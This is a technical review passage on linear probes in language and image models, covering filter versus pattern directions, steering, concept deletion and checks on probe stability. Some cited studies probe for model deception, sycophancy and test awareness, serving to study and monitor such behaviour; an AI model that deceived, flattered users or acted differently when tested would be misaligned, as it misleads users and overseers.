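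A probe's direction may be closer to the horse direction than the difference of means is, or further from it, depending on the noise. If both coordinates have noise with variance 0.01, the formula Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋) gives weights proportional to (1, 0.035), only 2 degrees from the horse direction, because the horse coordinate is so accurate that grass adds almost nothing. If the noise in the horse coordinate has variance 1 instead, the weights become (1, 3.5), and the probe relies mainly on grass, 74 degrees from the horse direction. The difference of means is the same in both cases.

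Haufe and colleagues accept that patterns cannot separate correlated causes. They argue that a pattern is still easier to interpret than a filter, because every coordinate a pattern highlights varies with the label, while a filter can highlight coordinates that have no relation to it. They add that data analysis alone cannot show whether two processes are correlated naturally or because of the experiment's design.

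A researcher can remove some of these correlations by balancing the examples. If grass were equally common in photographs with and without the concept, the difference of means would be exactly (1, 0). Pairs of examples that differ only in the concept balance every other factor at once. Fel and colleagues used pairs that showed the same bird on both backgrounds.

Marks and Tegmark, who probed for truth, balanced their city statements by adding negations. "The city of Paris is in France" is both true and likely, while its negation is false but contains the same familiar association. The correlation between truth and the probability assigned by the 70B model was 0.85 for the original statements and −0.63 for the negated ones. Training on both sets gave the difference of means a larger steering effect in the 13B model. But adding "smaller than" statements to the "larger than" ones cut the effect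 from 0.71 to 0.26 for false claims, although it made the probes more accurate on the Spanish claims. Balancing one factor evidently does not determine which direction works best for steering.

The difference of means can also classify much less accurately than the filter, by 31 percentage points in the distractor example. When Marks and Tegmark tested probes on new kinds of statements, the difference of means was less accurate than logistic regression in the 7B model but about as accurate in the two larger ones. A filter cancels the distractors in its training data, which helps less when new data contain different ones.

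### Detection, description and steering

For detection, the filter is the better choice as long as new inputs resemble the training data. Computing it as Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋) requires estimating Σ from more activations than there are dimensions. A researcher can use many unlabelled activations for this, provided they come from the same source as the labelled ones, because the covariance of both classes together gives the same direction as the covariance within classes. Without enough activations, the researcher has to add a penalty.

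The pattern is the relevant direction for describing how a network represents a concept, because the filter also depends on whatever it cancels. In the two-coordinate example, someone who read the filter (1, −1) as the concept would conclude that the concept lowers the second coordinate, when it has no effect on that coordinate.

Steering should also use the pattern, because adding μ₊ − μ₋ to the average negative activation produces the average positive one. Adding a filter direction changes other things too. In the same example, the vector (½, −½) equals the full concept shift (1, 0) minus half of the distractor (1, 1), so steering with it also lowers the distractor by half a standard deviation. This fits Sadeghi and Becker's finding that a direction close to the best one for detecting truthfulness steered less effectively than the difference of means. However, the difference of means also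 has side effects if the examples are unbalanced, so steering towards "horse" with (1, 0.6) would also steer towards grass.

The difference between the filter and the pattern is clearest when we try to delete a concept. Removing the filter direction (1, −1) from every activation leaves the class averages half a unit apart in both coordinates, so a new probe still classifies 60 percent of examples correctly. Removing the pattern direction (1, 0) makes the averages equal, and no linear probe can do better than chance. Fel and colleagues show that deleting a single direction removes all linear information about a concept only if that direction is the pattern. This may be partly why Boxo and colleagues could train and delete probes for deception dozens of times before the information was gone.

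The same rule holds for a finite training set, even when d is much larger than n. Every separating direction makes an angle of less than 90 degrees with the difference of means, so once the two classes have equal training means, no hyperplane can separate the examples. A new sample will have slightly different means, and nonlinear information may remain in how the activations vary around them.

LEACE, a method for deleting a concept, uses the filter to measure how much of the concept is present and then subtracts that amount along the pattern. In the two-coordinate example it turns (x₁, x₂) into (0.99x₂, x₂), which removes the concept from the first coordinate but keeps nearly all of the distractor there. Deleting the direction (1, 0) instead would set the first coordinate to zero, removing the distractor from it along with the concept.

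## How far apart are probe directions in real models, and does the choice matter?

Published cosine similarities between two directions for the same concept in the same model range from about 0.02 to 0.99. The similarity depends partly on the coordinates used for the activations, and two probes whose directions have a low cosine similarity can still rank inputs almost identically. On data like the training data, one well-tuned classifier usually detects a concept about as well as another. The choice of direction matters more for steering and for claims about how a network represents a concept.

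### Score correlation

A probe detects a concept only through its scores, so we can compare two probes by how closely their scores agree. Let w₁ and w₂ be their weight vectors and Σ the covariance matrix of the activations. The covariance of the two scores is w₁ᵀΣw₂. Dividing it by the standard deviations of both scores gives the score correlation:

w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ × w₂ᵀΣw₂).

If the coordinates are uncorrelated and all have the same variance, the score correlation equals the cosine similarity. Otherwise the two can differ widely. Suppose activations have two uncorrelated coordinates with standard deviations of 10 and 0.1.

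| First probe | Second probe | Cosine similarity | Score correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | (1, −3) | −0.80 | 0.998 |
| (0.1, 1) | (−0.1, 1) | 0.98 | −0.98 |

The probes in the top row have opposite weights on the second coordinate, but that coordinate hardly varies, so both scores depend mostly on the first. The probes in the bottom row point in almost the same direction, but their small weights on the first coordinate have opposite signs. That coordinate produces nearly all the variation in their scores, so they rank inputs in almost the opposite order.

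Changing the units of the coordinates changes the cosine between two weight vectors but not the correlation between their scores. If we divide each coordinate by its standard deviation, the weight vectors in the top row become (10, 0.3) and (10, −0.3), and their cosine rises from −0.80 to 0.998.

Researchers should estimate Σ from activations that neither probe was trained on, because any two probes whose scores equal the labels on every training example have a score correlation of 1 on those examples, however different their weights are.

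Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) call the score correlation "Mahalanobis cosine similarity" in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*. They trained logistic regression probes on one dataset, applied them to another, and computed their score correlation with a probe trained on the second dataset. They measured the probes' success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Across three language models and 24 datasets, the score correlation accounted for at least 93 percent of the variation in AUROC in every condition, while the ordinary cosine accounted for between 6 and 72 percent.

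Their theory explains why the relationship is nearly a straight line. Let s be the gap between the average scores of the two classes, divided by the standard deviation of the scores within a class. For balanced classes with Gaussian scores,

AUROC = Φ(s/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the reference probe separates the classes very widely, the score correlation with it is

s/√(4 + s²).

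For s = 1, the AUROC is 0.76 and the correlation is 0.45. For s = 2, they are 0.92 and 0.71. Both quantities level off as s grows, so plotting one against the other gives almost a straight line.

The expression s/√(4 + s²) is also the correlation between a probe's scores and the labels. This makes the result less surprising, because a reference probe that fits its labels almost perfectly has scores that nearly equal them. It also explains why the share of variation that the correlation accounted for fell from 98 to 79 percent when Ying and colleagues used the difference of means as the reference.

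### Coordinates and the angle between models

The coordinate problem also appears in real activations. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) covers four base models and their distilled successors, which a developer made by training each base model further on text from a stronger model. The probes were trained on 450 prompts, some harmful and some that only sound harmful, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" The activations had many more coordinates than there were prompts, between 3,584 and 5,120.

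For each pair of models, Tsatsos computed the difference of means between harmful and safe prompts in each model and compared the two directions, leaving out a different group of prompts in each of eight runs. In one model family, the cosine between the raw directions ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 over the runs. A few coordinates with very large values dominate a raw cosine, so it can change a lot when the prompts or the layer change. When Tsatsos divided each coordinate by its standard deviation in the base model, the cosine averaged 0.82 and varied little.

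| Base model | Raw cosine, range | Scaled cosine, average | Cosine between probe weights | Change in AUROC after transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.63 to 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.67 | −0.003 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 to 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.72 | −0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.75 to 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.75 | +0.003 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.92 to 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.77 | +0.010 |

The last column shows the results when Tsatsos applied the base model's logistic regression probe to the distilled model without retraining the probe. It ranked prompts about as well as before, even though the difference of means had turned by 31 to 35 degrees. The estimates are too uncertain to rule out a loss of a few hundredths.

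If each class were a round Gaussian cloud and the direction turned by an angle θ, the old probe would keep cos θ of the separation between the classes, which is 82 to 86 percent here. The old probes actually kept 88 to 98 percent, so the direction may have turned partly toward directions in which the prompts barely vary. This is weak evidence because it comes from only four models, and chat models trained from the same base models showed no consistent pattern.

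Tsatsos also built 38 directions from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt starts with "How". Distillation rotated them about as much as the harmfulness direction, so the rotation was not specific to harmfulness.

The cosines between probe weights are harder to interpret. Tsatsos did not measure how much two probes trained on the same model would differ. With 450 prompts in thousands of dimensions, the labels leave most of each weight vector undetermined. A cosine of 0.67 could therefore overstate how much the model changed.

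### Three directions for one decision

The lowest published cosines come from *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026). It tested 41 conflicts between a developer's standing instructions in the system prompt and a user's request, such as when the developer asks for JSON (a structured data format) and the user asks for plain text. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt in only 10 percent of cases. The probes used the activation at the last prompt token to predict which side the model would follow.

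They used 5,000 examples, half with each outcome, and three methods: the difference of means, the covariance-corrected direction Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), and logistic regression with a ridge penalty. At each method's best layer, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for the two outcomes) was 0.81 for the difference of means, 0.97 for the covariance-corrected direction and 0.92 for logistic regression. A classifier given only the type of conflict, the style of the two instructions and which side gave each instruction reached 0.80. The difference of means was therefore barely more accurate than this classifier, while the other two methods were much more accurate.

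The table gives the absolute cosine between directions, averaged over all layers. The researchers repeated the comparison on two other models and found the same order.

| Model | Difference of means and covariance-corrected | Difference of means and logistic regression | Covariance-corrected and logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.022 | 0.069 | 0.296 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.052 | 0.111 | 0.334 |
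| gpt-oss-20b | 0.031 | 0.049 | 0.367 |

The value of 0.022 is barely above the chance level for 4,096 dimensions.

A hyperplane has only one normal direction, apart from its sign, so the three different directions belong to three different hyperplanes, not to the same one as Balp-Straffon and colleagues describe. The probes also aren't equivalent as classifiers. If one has an accuracy of 0.81 and another 0.97 on the same balanced examples, they must disagree on at least 16 percent of them.

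The experiment cannot tell us why the directions differ, because all three of the causes described earlier may contribute:

- The methods have different objectives, and a filter can be nearly perpendicular to a pattern even with unlimited data.
- Sampling noise is probably large. The covariance correction inverts a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix estimated from at most 5,000 examples, which magnifies errors in the directions with little variance.
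- The labels may not determine the direction. By Cover's count, 5,000 activations in general position in 4,096 dimensions are almost certainly separable even if the labels are random.

The reported accuracies are almost certainly for held-out examples, because accuracy fell to about 0.50 when the researchers shuffled the labels. Training accuracy would have stayed much higher with so many weights. The reported accuracies are below 1, but they therefore don't show that the training examples overlap.

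### Directions that nearly coincide

Different methods sometimes give almost the same direction. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared logistic regression with the difference of means in a Llama model and a Qwen model. For compassion, the cosine between the two directions, averaged over layers, was 0.99 in Llama and 0.98 in Qwen. For honesty, it was 0.94 in Llama and 0.80 in Qwen.

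The paper attributes the cosine of 0.80 to greater overlap between honest and dishonest examples in Qwen, which makes logistic regression turn away from the difference of means to reduce its errors. This is plausible, but it does not by itself explain why the other cosines are so high. A strong ridge penalty would also keep logistic regression close to the difference of means, as would having few examples in a space with fairly even variance.

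In *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?*, Nolting, Schild and colleagues (2026) trained probes for sex on the 768-dimensional activations of an image network that recognises individual gorillas. Logistic regression and a linear support vector machine gave nearly the same direction in the later layers, but the difference of means gave a different one. Both classifiers reached an AUROC of up to 0.91 on gorillas that neither the network nor the probe had seen in training, while the difference of means peaked at 0.77.

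The training images were perfectly separable, but this is weak evidence that the activations encode sex, even though there were thousands of images and only 768 dimensions. All images of one gorilla have the same label, and the network's training pulls images of the same individual together. The probe may therefore have needed to separate only 46 clusters, one for each training individual, which is possible in 768 dimensions for almost any assignment of labels. The accuracy on new individuals is much better evidence that the activations encode sex.

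The two classifiers should agree because, on separable data, both approach the max-margin direction as the ridge penalty weakens. Their agreement therefore reflects their similar objectives and is not evidence that the data allow only one direction.

### The effect on detection

In the gorilla study, optimising a classifier mattered, but the choice of classifier made little difference. Varying the strength of the ridge penalty changed the AUROC on new individuals by only 0.008 on average in the second half of the network. But for RAPTOR, tuning the penalty noticeably improved accuracy on the harder datasets.

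The choice of method can also matter less than the choice of tokens or the kind of test data. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained five probes in Llama-3.1-8B for each of three properties: deception, high stakes, and sycophancy (here, agreeing with a user's false claim). Four of the probes combined either difference of means or logistic regression with either the last token or an average over tokens. The fifth was an attention probe, a logistic classifier that also learns how much weight to give each token.

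Every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.88 for every property on held-out examples from the training source. For deception, those examples came after a system prompt that called the assistant honest or deceptive. On a different set, in which the assistant plays a character and the answer itself is honest or a lie, the five probes scored between 0.55 and 0.71. That drop is much larger than most of the differences between methods.

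With logistic regression, averaging over tokens instead of using the last one raised the AUROC on the role-playing set from 0.55 to 0.71. For sycophancy on new arithmetic questions, the difference of means had a higher AUROC with the last token (0.88) than with averaging (0.80). Sycophantic and honest replies in that dataset differ mainly in the final answer, so averaging dilutes the difference.

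For choosing a detector, the angle between two probes adds little to a direct test on labelled examples from the intended use.

### The effect on steering

Because steering adds the whole vector, two directions that detect equally well may steer differently. Bajwa and Poesio steered with three of their five probes, adding each direction while the model read a transcript without the behaviour and then asking it whether the behaviour was present. They used Marks and Tegmark's scale to measure the effect, where 0 means no change and 1 means as much change as if the transcript had shown the behaviour.

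The table gives detection (AUROC) and steering effects on data from new sources, using the role-playing set for deception.

| Probe | Deception: detection | Deception: steering | High stakes: detection | High stakes: steering | Sycophancy: detection | Sycophancy: steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, averaged tokens | 0.65 | 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.80 | −0.92 |
| Logistic regression, averaged tokens | 0.71 | −0.02 | 0.77 | 0.12 | 0.83 | 0.02 |
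| Attention probe | 0.66 | 0.09 | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.54 |

For deception and high stakes, logistic regression was best at detection and the difference of means was best at steering. The steering gap may be partly due to vector length, because the researchers scaled the directions as Marks and Tegmark did, which makes the logistic regression vector shorter. Length probably does not explain the whole gap, since logistic regression at double strength (0.04 and 0.32) still had less effect than the difference of means at normal strength.

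For sycophancy, the attention probe's direction steered best. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that averaging over tokens had weakened the other two directions. They did not steer with the last-token difference of means, their best sycophancy detector on new data, so the reversal may be due to the choice of tokens rather than the method.

These effects are on the model's judgement of a transcript, and its own behaviour often did not change accordingly. In conversations from a new source, the high-stakes direction with an effect of 0.72 barely changed how seriously the model's replies treated the situation, as scored by a second language model. The sycophancy direction with an effect of −0.92 raised the sycophancy score from 1.0 to 9.4 out of 10, but it also made the text much less coherent.

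Balp-Straffon and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B on four of their conflicts and counted how often it followed the system prompt, leaving out broken text such as endless repetition. Without steering, the model did so in 13.2 percent of responses. They trained one logistic regression probe per conflict, and adding the average of the four directions at layer 12 raised compliance to 53.0 percent. The covariance-corrected direction separated the two outcomes best on these conflicts, but steering with it raised compliance to only 15.6 percent and caused refusals and repetition.

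The average also steered better than any of the four separate directions. At a somewhat lower strength, it gave 39.5 percent compliance, while the separate directions gave between 11 and 26 percent. A single probe trained on all four conflicts together had a high cosine similarity with the average but steered less well, so even a small angle between directions can matter.

The experiment covers one model and four conflicts, and in two of the eight test conditions steering had almost no effect. The automatic check also counted at least one future-tense answer as following an instruction to write in the present tense. The researchers did not steer with the plain difference of means, so we cannot tell whether it would have done better than the average of the four probes.

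The choice of direction does not always make much difference to steering. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* built steering vectors for 36 behaviours from seven types of prompt. For the same behaviour, vectors from different prompt types pointed in clearly different directions but worked about equally well overall. Steering was more reliable for behaviours whose positive and negative activations were better separated along the vector.

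### Detection without a causal effect

A direction may also predict a model's behavior without detectably influencing it. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, looked for a direction that predicts when a model will abandon a correct answer because the user objects. They took the difference of means between cases where the model gave in and cases where it did not, comparing only answers to the same question. They deleted this direction at every layer in three models and measured how often each model switched from a correct answer to a wrong one.

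| Model | AUROC of the direction | Change in switching rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | −2.1 points | −5.9 to +2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | +1.4 points | −2.0 to +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | −4.8 points | −8.3 to −1.2 |

All three directions predicted the outcome better than directions from shuffled labels, but deleting them had a clear effect only in Qwen2.5-7B, where it reduced switching from 17.8 to 13.0 percent.

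Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that a probe's quality predicts whether its direction has a causal role. Three results from three models are too few to establish this, since the models differ in more than the AUROC of their directions. The interval for Qwen2.5-1.5B also includes a reduction of 4.8 points, so its direction may have had the same effect. Each question appeared only once with each type of objection, so the two outcomes being compared always followed different types, and a direction could partly reflect the difference in wording. The study does show that better-than-chance prediction is not enough to establish that a model uses a direction.

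### Claims about representation

The choice of direction matters most when researchers call one vector the network's representation of a concept. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* found several directions in Llama-3.3-70B that could represent truth. The researchers trained a probe on many kinds of true and false statements, deleted its direction, and repeated the process, as Boxo and colleagues had done for deception. The first five directions were perpendicular to one another, yet each detected truth well in every domain.

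Removing the general directions revealed others that worked well in only one domain. Steering with these raised the model's confidence in correct answers relative to wrong ones, while steering with the general direction slightly reduced performance. A researcher looking for the best general detector and one looking for the best way to change answers would therefore have chosen different vectors, and both could have called theirs the truth direction.

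A probe can transfer poorly to another dataset even when a single direction works well on both. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on cases in which the model changed its answer to agree with the user, but a single probe trained on all the datasets together did well on both kinds of data.

A low cosine between two models can mislead in the same way. Nolting and colleagues compared probes for sex before and after training an image network to recognise individual gorillas. The cosine between the two directions fell from about 0.95 in the first layer to 0.25 in the last. But each probe still worked well on the other network's activations through most layers, including middle layers where the directions had already moved apart, and became clearly worse only near the output.

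## Which checks show whether a direction is fixed by the data?

A researcher can check whether the data fix a probe's direction by retraining the probe on separate examples and with different settings, then comparing the weights. Sometimes the researcher can tell before any training, from the number of examples and dimensions. But a direction can pass all of these checks and still correspond to something other than the intended concept, such as the format of the questions.

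### Sample size and effective rank

The easiest check is to report the number of examples n, the activation dimension d and the rank of the activations. If the n activations are linearly independent, the examples don't fix the direction, whatever the labels. If the classes overlap and no coordinate is redundant, the examples fix the direction for the logistic loss. When these numbers aren't enough to tell which case applies, a linear program can test whether the classes overlap.

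The rank counts every direction in which the activations vary, however little, but the effective rank gives less weight to directions with little variance. The effective rank, also known as the participation ratio, is d₂ = (Σ vⱼ)²/Σ vⱼ² from the theory of support vectors. It ranges from 1, when the activations vary in only one direction, to d. In *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chun, Polo and Chung (2026) measured an effective rank of about 10 in an 8-billion-parameter model while it evaluated 256 nested true-or-false expressions.

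Separability depends on the exact rank, so a probe can fit random labels even when the effective rank is low. However, a low effective rank suggests that much of the arbitrary part of w will barely affect the scores of similar inputs.

Estimating the effective rank takes many activations, but they don't need labels. With only 200 activations that vary equally in all 4,096 directions, the formula gives about 190 instead of 4,096.

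### Refitting on separate halves

The next check is to split the examples in half, train a probe on each half, and compute the cosine similarity between the two directions. A low cosine means another sample of this size would give a different direction. A high cosine means the method gives similar directions on both halves, although a different method might find another direction that fits equally well.

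*Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (Said, Oguntade and colleagues, 2026) applied this check to sentiment in four language models. The study split pairs of messages, one pleased and one annoyed, into halves of 28 and 32 pairs and computed the difference of means in each half. It kept all pairs about the same topic in the same half, because topics shared across halves would have inflated the agreement. Averaged over 100 splits, the cosine ranged from 0.74 to 0.87 in English, 0.59 to 0.76 in Hausa, and 0.10 to 0.40 in Yoruba.

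In the Yoruba case with a cosine of 0.10, a logistic regression probe at the same layer still classified 62.5 percent of new messages correctly. Accuracy can therefore be above chance even when a direction hardly reproduces. The weights of logistic regression probes reproduced less well than the difference of means in all 23 comparisons.

A formula from psychological testing, the Spearman–Brown correction, converts the agreement r between halves into the expected agreement between two full-sized samples:

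2r/(1 + r).

The square root of this figure estimates the cosine between the full-sample direction and the one unlimited data from the same source would give. The estimate is 0.96 for r = 0.87 and 0.43 for r = 0.10. The conversion assumes that the errors in the two halves are independent and shrink with more data as they do for simple averages, so it is only a rough guide for probes on separable data.

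Agreement between halves also gives a baseline for comparing the directions of different concepts. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) compares a direction for the cost of missed cases with one for the cost of false alarms. It first splits the patients into halves to see how closely the two halves agree on each direction. If the two estimates of each direction have a cosine of only 0.4, a cosine of 0.4 between the directions for the two costs is no evidence that they differ.

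Overlapping samples inflate the agreement between two directions, because the shared examples contribute the same noise to both. The stability test by Gao and colleagues had this weakness. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compares directions from 15 to 150 pairs with a reference direction from 500 pairs that include them. If the pairs contained only noise, the cosine between the average of m pairs and the average of all 500 would be about √(m/500), so it would still rise from 0.17 at 15 pairs to 0.55 at 150.

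### Changing the training settings

Refitting the probe on halves of the data tests whether its direction is stable. To test whether the data determine the direction, the researcher keeps the examples fixed and changes the training settings. Each change can, for different reasons, wrongly suggest that the data determine the direction.

| Change | What a different direction shows | Why the direction may stay the same anyway |
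|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Starting weights or batch order affect the result | Training from zero on the full dataset may not use the seed |
| Optimiser or training time | Training stopped early, or the loss has no minimum | A ridge penalty gives every converged optimiser the same answer |
| Ridge penalty | The examples allow different compromises between fit and weight length | With few examples and even variance, the whole ridge path is nearly straight |
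| Feature scaling | The direction depends on the units | The coordinates already have similar variances |

A fair test of whether the data fix a probe's direction includes training changes that could move the weights, such as switching off the regularization penalty and starting from large random weights. If the resulting directions differ but their scores on new activations have a correlation near 1, the difference hardly matters for detection.

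Choices made before training also affect the results. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied directions that supposedly show whether a model detects that it is being tested. Published descriptions of the method left some details open, such as which layers to include and which tokens to drop. Noël tried 12 versions consistent with those descriptions, and the choice of version accounted for 27.5 percent of the variance in the reported score, more than any other single factor.

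### Agreement as the sample grows

Repeating the split at several sample sizes shows whether more examples would help. If the only problem is sampling noise that averages out, the agreement between two halves of n examples each is about

n/(n + k),

where k is the sample size at which the agreement reaches 0.5. One measurement is enough for a rough forecast. To reach an agreement of 0.9, the English sentiment direction with r = 0.87 would need about 1.3 times as much data, and the Yoruba direction with r = 0.10 about 80 times as much. The second forecast is especially uncertain, because that agreement ranged from −0.12 to 0.28 when Said and colleagues chose other topics for the evaluation.

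If the curve levels off below 1, more examples of the same kind will not raise it to 1. The cause may be that the direction depends on the random starting weights, or that the two halves come from different sources. With unpenalised least squares, the curve can fall before it rises, because the weights are noisiest when n is close to d.

When there are many more examples than dimensions, a researcher can check whether both the direction and the study's conclusion reproduce. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) trained part-of-speech probes on two separate sets of about 88,000 words each, using a model with 1,024 coordinates per activation, and tracked a quantity computed from the probes' directions during the model's training. The curves from the two sets had a median rank correlation of 0.93, and the main event in the curve fell at the same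 training step in 23 of 24 layers.

### Shuffled labels and the margin

When a probe can fit any labels perfectly, its training accuracy is the same for real and random labels, but the margin sometimes differs. To check this, a researcher can shuffle the labels among the examples, find the largest margin for the shuffled labels, and repeat this perhaps 100 times. If the real labels give a larger margin than nearly all the shuffled ones, the real labels are related to the activations.

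Suppose we have 200 examples, half of them positive, each with 4,096 independent Gaussian coordinates of variance 1. The class means differ along one true direction. The table gives approximate results. Its last three columns are for the difference of means, which nearly coincides with the max-margin direction here.

| Gap between class means | Largest margin | Held-out accuracy | Cosine with true direction | Cosine between halves |
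|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.4 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 59% | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| 6 | 5.3 | 95% | 0.55 | 0.18 |

A larger margin than chance shows that there is a signal, but not that the direction is accurate. Shuffling changes the margin by only about 0.05 either way, so a gap of 2 would often pass the test and a gap of 6 would pass easily. Yet the direction is mostly noise in the second row, and even in the third it is 56 degrees from the true one.

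When shuffling labels, the researcher should give all examples from the same source the same label. In the gorilla study, this means shuffling labels between individuals rather than between images. Otherwise, the shuffled labels are harder to fit than the real ones even if the activations carry no information about sex.

Chun and colleagues use a related measure, N*, that doesn't require training a probe. It is the number of dimensions a random projection must keep for the two classes to remain separable. If the activations are linearly independent, N* averages n/2 over all possible labellings, which is 128 for their 256 expressions. A much lower value for the real labels shows that the classes are unusually easy to separate. In their experiments, an intermediate result became easy to separate by this measure just before the model wrote it, then quickly became harder to separate, while probe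 accuracy stayed high.

### Control tasks

Control tasks are an older check for a different problem. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether a probe that predicts a word's part of speech reads it from the activation or learns it separately for each word. They assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random and used that tag for every occurrence of the word. A probe can learn this task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

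They trained both kinds of probe on nearly 40,000 sentences, using activations from ELMo, an early language model. They called the difference between the two accuracies selectivity.

| Probe and layer | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of neurons, first layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

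The nonlinear probe was barely more accurate on the real task but much better at memorising, so high accuracy from that probe was weaker evidence about the activations.

Neither shuffled labels nor control tasks test whether a probe's weights point in a unique direction. Shuffled labels test whether the probe's fit could be due to chance, while control tasks test how much the probe can achieve through word identity alone. A control task gives each word one fixed random tag. This rule carries over to new sentences, so a probe can succeed on any word it saw in training. If each occurrence of a word got its own random tag, no probe could beat chance on held-out text.

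*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but it always has the same tag there. The best strategy for the control task is to memorise each word's tag and guess the most frequent tag for unfamiliar words.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* uses both kinds of check. Its probes predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will help when researchers insert them into another run. Activations from early positions help more often, so a probe could score well using position alone. One control gives each position a fixed random label, and the other shuffles the real labels within each position. All 50 main probes beat the shuffled-label control, by an average of 0.28 AUROC in Llama and 0.26 in Qwen, so they detected more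 than position.

### Stable directions for the wrong concept

A stable direction may still depend on how the researcher worded the examples. Noël wrote six prompts that announce a test and six that suggest ordinary use, then used all 36 pairs with the same task texts. Directions found with the same pair of prompts but separate halves of the texts had a cosine of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs had an average cosine of only 0.37, so most of each direction was specific to the wording.

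The wording of the prompt pair could even reverse a conclusion. Noël scored four sizes of the same model and correlated the scores with the logarithm of model size. The correlation was 0.94 with one prompt pair and −0.82 with another. More texts would not have helped, since the scores were already nearly free of noise from the sampling of texts.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem with types of reasoning in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*. They took 250 questions from each of three datasets, which they labelled deduction, induction and abduction (choosing the best explanation). Probes on 5,120-dimensional activations from Qwen3-14B identified the type with 100 percent accuracy on held-out questions. But each type came from a single dataset with its own vocabulary, style and layout, so the probes could equally well have been identifying the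 dataset.

To test this, Sahoo and colleagues predicted the activations from the dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the response, then subtracted these predictions from the activations. Accuracy fell to 33.5 percent, about chance. They conclude that the probes had detected only format.

This drop does not establish their conclusion, because the dataset and the reasoning type are the same variable in this design. Subtracting everything the dataset predicts makes the three average activations nearly equal, which removes any difference between reasoning types along with the format. They acknowledge that the method may remove real signal. Their steering test avoids this problem, but it used at most 15 questions. The difference-of-means direction corrected 40.0 percent of wrong answers, compared with 31.7 percent for random directions.

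The perfect accuracy is therefore not evidence that the model represents the types of reasoning separately, although it may do so. A better test would use questions of all three types in the same format.

### Deleting a direction

Some researchers delete a probe's direction from the activations and check whether the examples are still separable. With few examples, separability after the deletion does not show that the network holds a second copy of the concept.

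Suppose the n activations are linearly independent and we delete a direction v that is not a weighted sum of them. Such a direction exists only if n is at most d − 1. The edited activations are still linearly independent. If a weighted sum of them were zero, with weights not all zero, the same weighted sum of the original activations would be a nonzero multiple of v, so v would be a weighted sum of the original activations after all. A new probe can therefore separate the edited activations under any labels, including random ones.

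The result is slightly different if v is the fitted direction itself. *Obstructing Classification via Projection* (Haghighatkhah, Meulemans and colleagues, 2021) proved that deleting v ends perfect separation exactly when some line parallel to v meets the convex hulls of both classes. The difference of means satisfies this condition because it joins the two class averages, and the max-margin direction does because it joins the closest points of the hulls. Ridge logistic regression with a free intercept also satisfies it, since its weights are a multiple of the difference between a weighted average of the positive examples and a weighted average of the negative examples.

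After we delete such a direction, a new probe may still classify all but one of the training examples correctly. Deleting a ridge logistic direction leaves a single linear relation among the edited activations. The relation involves all n of them, so any n − 1 are still linearly independent. With 200 examples, a new probe can therefore classify at least 199 correctly, whatever the labels. If the researcher standardised the features and converted the weights back, the direction usually lies outside the span of the activations, and a new probe can then classify even all 200 correctly.

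Held-out accuracy is a better measure, but it can also make one copy of a concept look like several. In the last row of the margin table, the probe has a cosine of 0.55 with the only direction that carries the concept. Deleting the probe's direction leaves 83 percent of the gap between the class means, so a second probe can detect the same copy.

### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, turned repeated deletion into a method for removing information, called iterative nullspace projection. The method trains a linear classifier, deletes the directions it uses and repeats the process on what remains. They applied it to 300-dimensional word vectors for 7,500 male-leaning words, 7,500 female-leaning words and 7,500 neutral ones. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-leaning from female-leaning words fell from 100 to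 49.3 percent. They concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions.

The number of rounds depends heavily on the method, so it does not show how many directions a network uses to represent a concept. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) deleted only the difference of means from the same kind of word vectors. Accuracy fell to 50.6 percent in one step, while iterative projection needed 14 rounds to get that low. The single deletion also changed only 8 of the 120 nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words, compared with 43 for 35 rounds of iterative projection.

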